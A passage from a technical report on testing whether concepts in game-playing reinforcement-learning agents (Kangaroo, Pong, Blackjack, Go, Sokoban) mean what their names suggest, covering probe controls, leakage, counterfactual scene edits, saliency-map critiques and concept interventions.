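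Games have no words to label at random, so the control needs some other recurring unit. For Kangaroo, one could divide the screen into cells and randomly label each cell yes or no, with as many yes labels as the real concept has. This control is especially useful here because the ladders never move, so a probe can identify "on the lowest ladder" by memorising player positions, even if the activations don't represent ladders. If the probe learns the random labels equally well, its score on the real concept shows only that the agent represents where the player is.

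Time can cause the same problem, since the player tends to be higher up late in an episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. On average, their chance of ranking a successful state above a failed one was higher by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. With an agent, one could shuffle the labels among states from the same stage of the episode.

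If a control task gives low selectivity, the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the concept is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74 percent on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. It was the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although another test had ranked it best. The paper's explanation is that the language model's own activations can make random tags easy to learn, for example by clearly identifying each word. A high score on the control task is then partly due to the activations and not only to the probe. The same would be true of the Kangaroo control, since any competent agent represents the player's position.

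### Matching single neurons to formulas

A probe combines all the activations, so it can find a concept that no single neuron represents. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) instead looks for a description of each neuron in agents that play Blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft.

The method starts with simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17" or "the left leg touches the ground". A neuron counts as on when its activation is above zero. Using 10,000 states, an algorithm searches for the combination of up to five concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matches when the neuron is on. The score is Jaccard similarity, the same overlap measure used for heatmaps, but counted over states instead of grid points.

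For Blackjack, Jiang and colleagues list five neurons with scores between 0.60 and 0.92, four of which are in the table. For comparison, the last column gives the overlap a neuron would get if it were always on, which equals the share of states where the formula is true. These shares were calculated for this report from the rules of the game, for opening hands only. The 10,000 states also include later hands, so the comparison is approximate.

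| Neuron | Best formula | Overlap | Overlap if always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Neuron 28 is a convincing match, and it makes sense because a player with 17 or more should usually stop drawing cards. Neuron 6 scores nearly as high, but its formula is true so often that a neuron that was on in every state would score about as well. The overlap is therefore almost no evidence that neuron 6 detects what the formula describes. This is the reverse of the base-rate problem in the ladder example.

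The search also favours high scores because, among so many possible formulas, one will often fit reasonably well by chance, particularly in a game with only three numbers in its state. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how high chance scores can be, but Jiang and colleagues don't report this or the average score over all neurons. They do change individual states to see whether the neuron and the action respond as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence than the overlap.

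### Leakage

A concept can match every label and still carry more information than its name suggests, which is known as leakage. Suppose that `on_ladder` is 0.95 when the player is on a ladder with no monkey nearby, and 0.75 when there is a monkey. With a cut-off of 0.5, its F1 is 1, but the policy can use the difference to decide when to punch. Someone who reads the rule "go up if on a ladder" would not know that monkeys can affect what the agent does. The valuation functions in Rößler's agents can't leak in this way because they receive only the offset from one ladder, but a concept layer that works from pixels can, because it has access to everything on the screen.

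Leakage is more likely when reward can change the concept layer. Zabounidis and colleagues train the concepts and the policy together, so the concept values can come to encode any extra information that raises the return. LICORICE freezes the concept layer before training the policy on it. For concepts with a fixed set of values, it also gives the policy only the most likely value, so the policy can't get extra information from whether a yes-or-no concept scored 0.95 or 0.75.

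An incomplete list of concepts increases an agent's incentive to encode other information in its concept values. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed Orientation and Position from the hard version of their agents, the win rate in two-against-two games fell from 0.83 to 0.23. With the remaining three concepts and a residual layer, it was 0.51. The residual layer carries information that the concepts leave out, and the researchers reduce its correlation with the concepts so that it doesn't duplicate them. But with this layer, the policy no longer depends only on things a person can name.

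To test for leakage, a researcher can take only states that people gave the same label, such as those where the player is on a ladder, and train a small probe to predict something else, such as whether a monkey is nearby, from the concept's value alone. If the probe's accuracy exceeds the base rate, the value is leaking information about the monkey.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect that a concept is missing from the list. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat describes places by their distances from the North Pole and the South Pole, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But digging down brings a person closer to both poles. The two known concepts are negatively related to each other, yet both are related in the same way to depth, which is not on the list. The researchers call this contradiction "frustration"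 and search for it by comparing the named concepts with unnamed features found in a larger network.

In 50 simulations, their measure was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one when they weighted each feature by how much it mattered for the task (p = 0.005), but not without the weighting (p = 0.12). They have not tried the method on reinforcement-learning agents, and it would not reveal that `on_ladder` holds for the wrong ladder. It could, however, detect when a set of concepts leaves out something the agent relies on, even if each concept matches its label perfectly.

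### Poor locality

A network can also predict a concept correctly but from the wrong part of the image, which is called poor locality. In DoorKey, for example, the agent needs the key to open the door, and the key disappears from the grid when the agent picks it up. A network could therefore learn to predict "the door is open" by checking whether the key is gone.

Suppose an episode takes 40 steps: 20 before the agent has the key, 5 while it carries the key to the door, and 15 after the door is open. The network is wrong only in the 5 carrying steps, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.86, but its accuracy on those 5 steps alone is zero. It therefore helps to check what else in the scene tends to occur with a concept, and to report the score for states where one is present without the other. An agent that walks straight from the key to the door produces few such states, and random sampling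 may miss them.

The ladders in Kangaroo are fixed, so a network that works from pixels could recognise "on the middle ladder" from the player's position alone. Ordinary play may contain no state where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, in which case labelling more states would not reveal it.

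## Changing the scene to see whether the concept follows

If a concept's intended meaning and an unintended one always agree in ordinary play, a tester can create a state where they differ. A counterfactual test changes one thing in a scene and checks whether the concept responds as its intended meaning requires. In Kangaroo, for example, the ladders never move, so a player on the lowest ladder is always two floors below the top one. A tester has to move a ladder to find out which of these two facts the concept represents.

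### The ladder test

Suppose the player is on the lowest ladder, in the layout from the three-offset example. The top ladder is directly above, two floors up, and the middle ladder is one floor up and 100 units to the left. At least three meanings make `on_ladder` true here:

- The player is on this ladder, at an offset of (0, 0).
- The player is directly below this ladder, two floors down, at an offset of (0, 100). This is a wrong-ladder meaning like those in Rößler's runs.
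- The player is at a certain spot on the screen, wherever the ladders are. Rößler's valuation functions cannot learn this because they receive only offsets, but a network that works from pixels can.

The table shows whether the predicate should be true of at least one ladder after each change.

| Change | On this ladder | Two floors below this ladder | At this spot on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
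| None | true | true | true |
| Move the top ladder 40 units left | true | false | true |
| Move the lowest ladder 40 units left, but not the player | false | true | true |
| Move the lowest ladder and the player 40 units left | true | false | false |
| Remove the top and middle ladders | true | false | true |
| Replace the lowest ladder with a piece of fruit | false | true | true |
| Mirror the whole scene | true | true | false |

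Moving the lowest ladder together with the player rules out both unintended meanings. But a predicate that is always true would pass too, so the test also needs a change that should make the concept false, such as moving the ladder out from under the player.

Mirroring the scene has limited use as a test because it leaves the top ladder directly above the lowest one. The version of `on_ladder` that holds at only three offsets would pass the mirror test on the lowest and middle ladders and fail only on the top one. The tester should therefore repeat each change with the player on every ladder.

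For Rößler's valuation functions, the test is only a spot check, since each row amounts to looking up a few points on a heatmap. It is more useful for agents without such a map, such as a network that takes pixels as input and outputs a single value for "on a ladder".

The expected effect of moving an object also depends on the game. As Shindo and colleagues describe the concepts, raising a ladder by one floor in Kangaroo should make `left_of_ladder` false for a player to its left, but raising a diver in Seaquest should not change `left_of_diver`.

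If an agent works from an object-centric state, the tester can edit the list of objects. This is enough for reading a predicate in a single state, but it doesn't change the game. If the tester moves a ladder in the list, for example, the agent can't climb it at its new position. To let the agent keep playing in the altered scene, the tester has to change the game itself. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers overwrite values in the game's memory while it runs. *HackAtari* (2024) is a collection of games altered this way. The method can only change what the game keeps in memory.

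### Three classes of intervention

Some changes to a picture don't test a concept. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes three classes of intervention. The last column of the table adds an example for `on_ladder`.

| Class | What changes | Their example | Example for `on_ladder` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The pixels, but neither the game state nor the concept | Noise that a person wouldn't notice | Blurring the area around a ladder |
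| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game state, but not the concept | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry | Moving the player and the ladder together |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the game state and, by accident, the concept | Teleporting the agent to a new position | Moving the player up a floor to test the effect of height, which also takes the player off the ladder |

An intervention's class depends on the concept being tested. For example, moving the top ladder preserves "on the lowest ladder" but may change "left of the top ladder". A test also needs interventions that deliberately make the concept false. These don't fit any of the three classes, since a fat-hand intervention changes the concept by accident.

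Atrey and colleagues developed this scheme to examine saliency maps. Many saliency methods blur or mask part of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. Most of these changes to the image are distortions that produce images the game would never show, and the network's response to such an image may not mean much. Even when the response is meaningful, it is a response to changed pixels, and changing pixels doesn't necessarily change any concept.

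To find out how researchers used these maps, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further evidence. For two of these, the researchers had changed something in the scene, and for the third, they had collected more saliency maps.

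Some claims were also impossible to refute. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that an agent did not misunderstand something. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim name the salient concepts, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result. Researchers can then change the scene and check whether the agent behaves as predicted.

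### What happened to the maps when the scene changed

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims on agents that play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the saliency map was bright at the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, much like the "at this spot on the screen" meaning of `on_ladder`.

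Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In the maps for this game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They kept it at one value for the whole game.
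- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

In every case the agents earned different rewards, usually because they died early, so the display did affect how they played. The saliency of the score, however, followed almost the same course as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the interventions and was statistically significant for only one. A saliency map alone would not have shown which changes harmed the agent.

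The third claim was that agents pay more attention to nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies became more salient as it came closer (r = −0.28), while the others showed little or no such relation. (The paper also reports −0.298 for a second enemy, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.0298.) When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, they found no significant effect on salience for any of the five.

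This result is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment could not rule out an effect as large as the one in ordinary play. For the enemy with the clear correlation, the slope was −0.008 in ordinary play and −0.011 after the intervention, but the second estimate was very uncertain (p = 0.75). Atrey and colleagues cautiously conclude that there is at best a very weak causal dependence.

The experiments cover two games and one type of network, and the survey describes practice up to 2019. Later researchers have built on both. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) cite the negative result when describing the limits of saliency maps, and show people altered scenes instead. The game Pong then provided a clearer example of a map that looked sensible but hid a problem.

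### Pong

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. Neural agents play well, and Delfosse and colleagues' saliency maps for them highlight the ball and both paddles. The highlighting looks reasonable, since a good player watches all three.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem through their own Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), described earlier, which choose actions from hand-coded relations such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. A small network chooses the action. After training, an algorithm converts this network into a decision tree, so a person can follow the comparisons that led to an action.

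In one state, the tree made the agent move up because of the agent's vertical distance from the *opponent's* paddle. The researchers looked more closely at the opponent only after seeing this, and noticed that it follows the ball with a small delay. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

The neural agents had the same weakness. Like the SCoBots, they did no better than random against an invisible opponent.

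One could object that an invisible opponent produces an image unlike any the agents had seen in training. A gentler change avoids this problem. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent and otherwise plays as usual. All the objects remain visible in ordinary positions, but the paddle no longer shows where the ball is. *HackAtari* gives these scores:

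| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 ± 3.4 | −12.6 ± 2.4 |
| Neural agent trained with the lazy enemy | not given | 18.1 ± 4.4 |
| People | −13.7 ± 2.3 | −12.2 ± 6.4 |
| Random moves | not given | −20.1 ± 0.4 |

The first agent won by about 21 to 5 in ordinary Pong but lost by about 21 to 8 in the altered game. A neural network can learn to play the altered game well, since the agent trained on it did slightly better than the first agent had done in ordinary Pong.

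The people were weak players, and in the altered game they scored about the same as the first agent. But unlike the agent, they were hardly affected by the change. Delfosse and colleagues report that random moves score about −20.7 in ordinary Pong. By that baseline, the agent lost about 80 percent of its lead over random play, while the people kept all of theirs.

The agent still did better than random, so it may have been using the ball to some extent. The paddle also stops at about the height where it hit the ball, which is still a useful clue when the ball travels almost horizontally.

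SCoBots are easy to repair because a person can remove individual objects or relations before training. For example, an expert could block only the vertical distance between the paddles. Delfosse and colleagues instead removed the opponent from the list of objects, which produced the agents mentioned earlier that can play both versions.

Making the opponent invisible doesn't change these agents' input, so their success against it is less impressive than it sounds. But the experiment does show that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it wins by returning steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

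The repair also depended on an expert recognising the wrong relation, and on the agent not needing that relation. The same repair wouldn't work in Kangaroo if a concept referred to the wrong ladder, because the agent couldn't learn to climb the top ladder once an expert had removed it from the list.

### Games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested many agents in a similar way. They chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because earlier researchers had often made games harder, and a lower score might have reflected only the greater difficulty. They stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, removed the monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo, and moved the player's shields by 1 or 3 pixels in Space Invaders.

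Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary game, about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. Every type of agent scored much lower on the altered games, which comprised about 30 versions of 17 games. Even IMPALA, a neural agent that still outperformed human experts on average, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games the researchers examined most closely.

SCoBots lost the least, about 20 percent overall and less than 30 percent in 9 of those 15 games. Colour changes had very little effect on agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. An agent with a correct list of objects and positions may therefore still rely on the wrong ones.

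For comparison, about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) played the same 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The average score was higher in the altered version for 13 games, usually by a lot. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version has police cars that constantly chase the player but also rewards each robbery more. It fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

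Two features of the study probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers selected these 15 altered games partly because most agents did badly in them and people seemed likely to do well. The participants also played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice, although fatigue would have made them play worse. A group that played the ordinary game twice would have shown how much practice matters. Still, neither feature explains why the agents' scores fell across the larger set of games.

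Blüml and colleagues also point out that the drops are hard to compare because their altered games have no common scale of difficulty, and that developers might tune agents to these particular changes. The paper's title claims more than the experiments could show, but a footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to such simplifications.

### Why a lower score does not locate the fault

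When an agent's score drops in a changed scene, the cause may be a concept, a rule or some other part of the policy. In Pong, SCoBots use fixed formulas for relations, and the one for the distance between the paddles measured exactly that. The agent failed because it relied on this distance instead of the ball's position. In the wrong-ladder runs, by contrast, the rule was right but the concept was wrong.

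In the platform game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin. Delfosse and colleagues recount an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained agents with the coin always at the end of the level and then moved it. The agents kept going to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They may never have learned to recognise coins, or they may have recognised the coin and had no reason to go to it. The experiment doesn't settle which, because the agents would take the same route in both cases.

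A score can fall even when no concept is involved. In *HackAtari*, the neural agent scored 1838 ± 650 in ordinary Kangaroo but 0 in a version without monkeys and coconuts, while people improved from 2344 to 12,200. An agent trained on this safe version also scored 0, so the first agent's drop need not mean that it failed to adapt. The first agent had probably earned most of its points by punching monkeys, which the safe version lacks. It could have recognised every ladder and still scored 0, because it had never learned that climbing to the joey earns points.

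The tester therefore has to read the predicate while the scene is changed. Suppose the tester moves the lowest ladder and the player together, and the player no longer climbs. In an agent like Rößler's, the values at each stage narrow down the fault:

| What the tester finds | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The object list has the wrong position for the ladder | Object detection |
| `on_ladder` is low for the moved ladder | The concept |
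| `on_ladder` is high for the moved ladder, but another rule has a higher probability | The rule weights, or another predicate |
| The rules favour going up, but the agent as a whole does not | The neural policy or the blending weight |
| The agent as a whole favours going up | Chance, or the game doesn't let the player climb there |

The tester should use the probabilities rather than a single action, because with small rule weights even a correct agent often fails to climb at any given step.

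Checking the predicate's value also reveals failures that don't affect the return. If `on_ladder` becomes false but the neural half of the agent climbs anyway, the return stays the same even though the concept has failed. Changing the concept's value while leaving the scene alone can then show whether the agent acts on the concept at all.

Agents without named concepts are harder to test because the tester has to rely on a probe, which may fail in the changed scene. A probe trained on ordinary Pong to read the ball's height from a neural agent's activations may learn to read the height of the enemy's paddle instead, since the two are almost always the same. Against the lazy enemy, such a probe would give wrong values even if the activations still contained the ball's position.

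To check whether the agent still represents the ball, the tester can train a second probe on labelled frames from the altered game. If that probe can predict the ball's height in new frames from that game, and outperforms the same probe trained on an untrained copy of the agent, the agent probably represents the ball but doesn't use it enough.

### Can people spot a flawed agent from altered images?

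Olson and colleagues choose a different action and have a generative model produce a scene in which the agent would take it, rather than choosing what to change in the scene themselves. The generated scene, which they call a counterfactual state, should differ as little as possible from the original. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. In the generated image, one enemy is missing and the agent would move right instead, which suggests that this enemy mattered for the decision.

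The model learns to redraw game screens from a compressed description of the scene and the agent's probabilities for each action. Training removes information about the agent's choice of action from the description, so the model needs both inputs to redraw the original screen. When the researchers change the probabilities, the picture therefore changes in ways that match the new action.

Olson and colleagues ran two studies with people who were not experts in machine learning. One tested whether the generated images looked like the real game. In the other, participants tried to identify a flawed agent. Those who saw counterfactual images did so more effectively than those who saw either similar images from the real game or no explanation.

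*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) examines such a flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see the laser cannon, the object the player controls. It used both its own method and the one by Olson and colleagues to generate images for the opposite of the agent's action. Neither method moved the cannon in the example images, though both sometimes did for a normal agent.

A viewer therefore has to notice that something never changes, and a few images may not be enough. If the cannon moves in 40 percent of the images for a normal agent (an invented figure), a set of five images would still show no movement about 8 percent of the time.

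This method can fail for concepts like `on_ladder` because the generative model learns from screens recorded while the agent plays, so it tends to reproduce whatever always occurs together on them. In Pong, a model trained on ordinary games would probably move the ball and the opponent's paddle together, and the viewer could not tell which of them the agent was following. In Kangaroo, the training screens would never show a ladder in a different place. Generated images can reveal that an agent ignores an object, but a tester still has to change the scene deliberately to separate two meanings that agree throughout training.

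### Scenes too strange to be informative

A changed scene can be so far from anything in training that a wrong response reveals little about what the concept means in use. The ladder test has this problem too, because moving the top ladder 40 units to the left puts the player at an offset of (40, 100) from it, which never occurs in training. A function that has learned "two floors below this ladder" might return a high value there just because its value is high at (0, 100), and it would then pass the test despite having learned the wrong meaning.

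Removing the top ladder avoids this because it creates no new offsets. But for a network that works from pixels, the empty space where the ladder was is also new, so the best change depends on the agent's input. It also helps to start with small changes and increase them gradually. A failure of `on_ladder` when the ladder and the player have moved together by only a few pixels is much more informative than a failure at the other end of the screen.

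Other concepts can serve as a control. For example, moving a ladder should not affect `close_by_monkey`. If the network's values for both `close_by_monkey` and `on_ladder` change, the edit has probably disturbed the network as a whole, and the change in `on_ladder` is weak evidence that the concept tracks ladders. Another control, used in Pong, is to train another agent in the altered game to check whether the same kind of agent can cope with the new scenes at all.

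Whether a failure matters also depends on how people want to use the concept. Suppose the agent will only ever play the first level of Kangaroo. Someone predicting when the player will climb can safely read "two floors below that ladder" as "on this ladder" wherever the two agree. But someone who wants to know which ladder the agent is responding to would get the wrong answer even in that level.

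People also do worse in unfamiliar scenes. When Blüml and colleagues changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, participants' scores fell, perhaps because they were tired or had memorised a safe route. The lower scores don't show that participants misunderstood what a wall is.

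## Checking whether the agent acts on the concept

A learned concept can hold for the right objects in every altered scene and still have no effect on what the agent does. To test for an effect, a researcher leaves the scene unchanged, sets the concept's value by hand, and compares the agent's action probabilities before and after. The probabilities have to change in the way the rule or the concept's meaning requires, since a careless edit can change them just by disrupting the network. Raising `on_ladder`, for example, should make the player more likely to climb, not punch.

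### Setting a predicate in a rule

When the agent follows explicit rules, a tester can calculate how changing a concept's value affects the agent's actions. In the example from the first section, `left_of_ladder` is 0.9 for the ladder on the player's platform and 0.1 and 0.05 for the other two. Under the rules, the probability of going right is 0.53. If the tester changes the 0.9 to 0, the "or" of the three values falls to 0.1 and all three actions become equally likely.

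Suppose instead that the 0.9 belonged to a ladder on another floor. Setting the value for the player's own ladder to 0 would change nothing, and the agent would become less likely to go right only when the tester changed the value for the other ladder. Changing one ladder's value at a time therefore shows which ladder the agent responds to.

The agent also has a neural policy, which works from pixels that the edit leaves unchanged. The edit therefore changes the final probabilities only (1 − β) times as much as it changes the rules' probabilities, where β is the neural policy's share. With β at 0.7, the drop from 0.53 to 0.33 shrinks to about 6 percentage points. Editing a movement predicate would have no effect on the final probabilities if β were 1.

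### The rules in the full games

In the full games, with enemies, a separate set of rules determines β. Training adjusts the weights of these rules, and Rößler lists the results:

| Game | Condition | Gives control to | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | A monkey is close | Neural policy | 1.00 |
| Kangaroo | A thrown coconut is close | Neural policy | 0.50 |
| Kangaroo | Nothing is around | Movement rules | 0.01 |
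| Seaquest | An enemy is close | Neural policy | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | A missile is close | Neural policy | 0.20 |
| Seaquest | A diver is visible | Movement rules | 0.02 |
| Seaquest | Six divers are on board | Movement rules | 0.02 |
| Seaquest | Oxygen is low | Movement rules | 0.24 |

(The text of the thesis says that having six divers on board gets the slightly higher weight, but the listed weights give it to low oxygen.)

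In the episodes Rößler plots, β was almost always above 0.5, and he concludes that the agents largely ignored their movement rules. The agents also seldom reached the joey, which fits this conclusion.

If the blending module compares the strongest rule on each side in the same way as the movement rules compete with each other, the movement rules always keep at least a quarter of the influence over actions, not the 1 percent that a weight of 0.01 might suggest. With a monkey fully "close", β is e^1.00 / (e^1.00 + e^0) ≈ 0.73, leaving about 0.27 for the movement rules. With no monkey or coconut in the scene, β is 1 / (1 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.50, which agrees with the drop to one half that Rößler observed. The movement rules' share could be smaller if the module sharpens the difference between the two sides before comparing them.

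The low weight means that the condition itself hardly affects β. In a scene with no monkey, changing "nothing is around" from 1 to 0 would change β by only a quarter of a percentage point. In Seaquest with an enemy close by, changing "six divers are on board" from 0 to 1 would lower β from 0.731 to 0.727. With six divers on board, the agent is supposed to surface and complete the rescue, but its rule for surfacing gets almost no extra control. Low oxygen would lower β more, to 0.68.

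Shindo and colleagues kept a term in the training objective that is meant to prevent this by rewarding the agent for an evenly split β, measured by the entropy −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β). But its coefficient is only 0.01, so moving β from 0.73 to 0.5 improves the objective by about 0.001. That may be too little to outweigh the points the neural policy earns by punching monkeys.

The rules can therefore mislead anyone who reads them as the agent's reasons. Suppose the player walks right on a floor where the ladder is also on the right. The rule `right_ladder() :- left_of_ladder(player, Ladder)` holds, so a reader would conclude that the player is heading for the ladder. But these agents had learned to walk to the far right and wait there for monkeys. If the neural policy gives going right a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure), the whole agent goes right with a probability of 0.80. Setting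 `left_of_ladder` to 0 for the player's own ladder lowers this only to 0.75. The rule describes the scene correctly and recommends going right, but the agent would probably have gone right without it. An explanation of a single step should therefore include at least β and the neural policy's own preference.

A high weight doesn't prove that the agent uses a rule either. The rule about coconuts has a weight of 0.50 but never applied in play. By the same arithmetic, setting its predicate to 1 in an empty scene would raise β from 0.50 to 0.62. The test would show that the predicate can influence the agent, though it never does in play. To measure actual use, a tester should set each predicate only to values it takes in play and weight the effects by how often those values occur.

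### Setting a unit in a concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, the policy after the concept layer is a neural network, so a tester can't predict the effect of changing a concept's value by reading a rule. But the concepts still have their own units, and the tester can overwrite a unit's value before it reaches the policy.

Zabounidis and colleagues did this with the defenders in their game of tag. When they fixed Range at "close enough to tag", the defenders were much more likely to try to tag an opponent. When they fixed Strategy at "left" or "right", the defenders moved towards that side to intercept the attackers. Both changes fit the concepts' names. When they set Target so that both defenders pursued the same opponent, the team won less often. This is weaker evidence about Target, because almost any wrong value could have made the team play worse.

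A more demanding test is to correct the concepts. At every step, a program replaced any wrong predicted values with the true ones. If the policy had learned to use a concept in a way that didn't match its name, the true values would probably not help. In simulation, the predictions needed little correction. The win rate of the hard version, whose policy receives only the concepts, rose from 0.83 to 0.84 with two players per team, from 0.74 to 0.80 with three, and from 0.78 to 0.86 with five.

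On real robots, where the agent's estimates of several concepts were little better than guesses, correcting the concepts made a large difference. The table shows win rates for the hard version with two players per team.

| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation and Position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All except Strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
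| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |

With every concept corrected, the defenders won 19 of 20 games instead of 5, and most of the gain came from correcting Orientation and Position. So the policy after the concept layer had transferred well to the robots, and the losses came mostly from errors in detecting the concepts.

Correcting more concepts didn't always help. In the robot games, the defenders won more often with two concepts corrected than with four. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that correcting Range and Target but not Strategy made the Strategy predictions worse, perhaps because the robots then got into different situations. But the difference is only four games out of 20 and could be due to chance.

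Correcting the concepts did not help the soft version, which has three concepts and a residual layer, on the robots. It won 2 of 20 games without correction and none with it. Nobody can correct the residual layer, because its units have no names and therefore no true values.

### Machine-found concepts in Go

The tag players' concepts came from an expert. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, had an algorithm find the concepts instead, for agents that play the board game Go on a small 7 by 7 board. The method, called PRISM, has three steps:

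1. Train an ordinary agent, whose network condenses each board position into 128 numbers, and then freeze that network.
2. Collect these numbers from many positions and sort them into 64 groups of similar positions with a standard clustering algorithm. Each group counts as a concept.
3. Train a new policy that receives only the number of the group to which the current position belongs.

The new policy played as well as the ordinary agent, winning about 99 percent of its games against the Go program GnuGo.

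Pravetz then took 500 positions and replaced the group number in each with five others, one at a time. The preferred move changed in 69.4 percent of these 2,500 trials. In half of the positions, at least four of the five replacements changed the move, while in others the group hardly affected the choice.

This result is not very surprising, because the policy receives only the group number, so that number must cause any difference in its preferences. The trials measure only how often two groups lead to different moves. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁵, which is consistent with a comparison against a change rate of 50 percent. But if the group had no effect, a policy that always picks its preferred move would never change its move, so the relevant comparison is a change rate of zero.

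The second experiment measured how much each concept matters for winning. Whenever the position belonged to a chosen group, the agent made a random legal move instead of the one it would have chosen. Without these random moves, it won every game.

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves there |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
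| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Losing C16 cost the agent almost half its wins, although C47 occurs more than twice as often. How often an agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to how much depends on it. (The paper also mentions three concepts whose removal improved the win rate, which is impossible for an agent that already wins every game.)

In this experiment, "removing" a concept means that the agent plays badly in certain positions. The experiment shows that good moves matter more in C16 positions than in C47 positions, but it doesn't show that the agent needs C16 as a concept to find those moves. A better test would replace C16 with the most similar other group, because the agent would still play sensibly but could no longer tell the two groups apart.

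Nobody knows what C16 means. Pravetz gave the groups no human labels, and they may not correspond to anything a Go player would recognise. The groups also depend on the clustering algorithm's random starting point. When he repeated the clustering from other starting points, the overall structure was similar, but many positions that had shared a group no longer did.

The win rates also call for some caution, because winning on a board this small doesn't require an understanding of Go. Another agent's network put every position it encountered into a single group, so its policy couldn't respond to the board, but the agent still won 98 percent of its games against GnuGo.

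### Editing a direction in a hidden layer

When an agent has no concept layer, a tester must first find the concept with a probe. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. To make the agent represent the concept more strongly, the tester adds that direction to the activations while the agent runs.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had learned from reward alone, without a built-in way to simulate future moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it planned ahead anyway.

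They looked for two concepts on each square of the grid:

- From which direction will the player next step onto this square, if ever?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off this square, if ever?

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square. Probes given the 32 numbers for a single square predicted both concepts far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent had probably computed the values internally.

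To edit a concept, the researchers took the numbers g for one square and added the probe's weights w for the value they wanted:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and added the appropriate direction to the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. The routes were for the player in one set of levels and for a box in the other. Each set had 25 designs, which they rotated and reflected to make 200 levels. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This criterion is strict because an agent that the edit had merely confused would rarely solve the level.

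As a control, the researchers added random directions of similar length. The table shows the percentage of successes, averaged over five probes or five sets of random directions.

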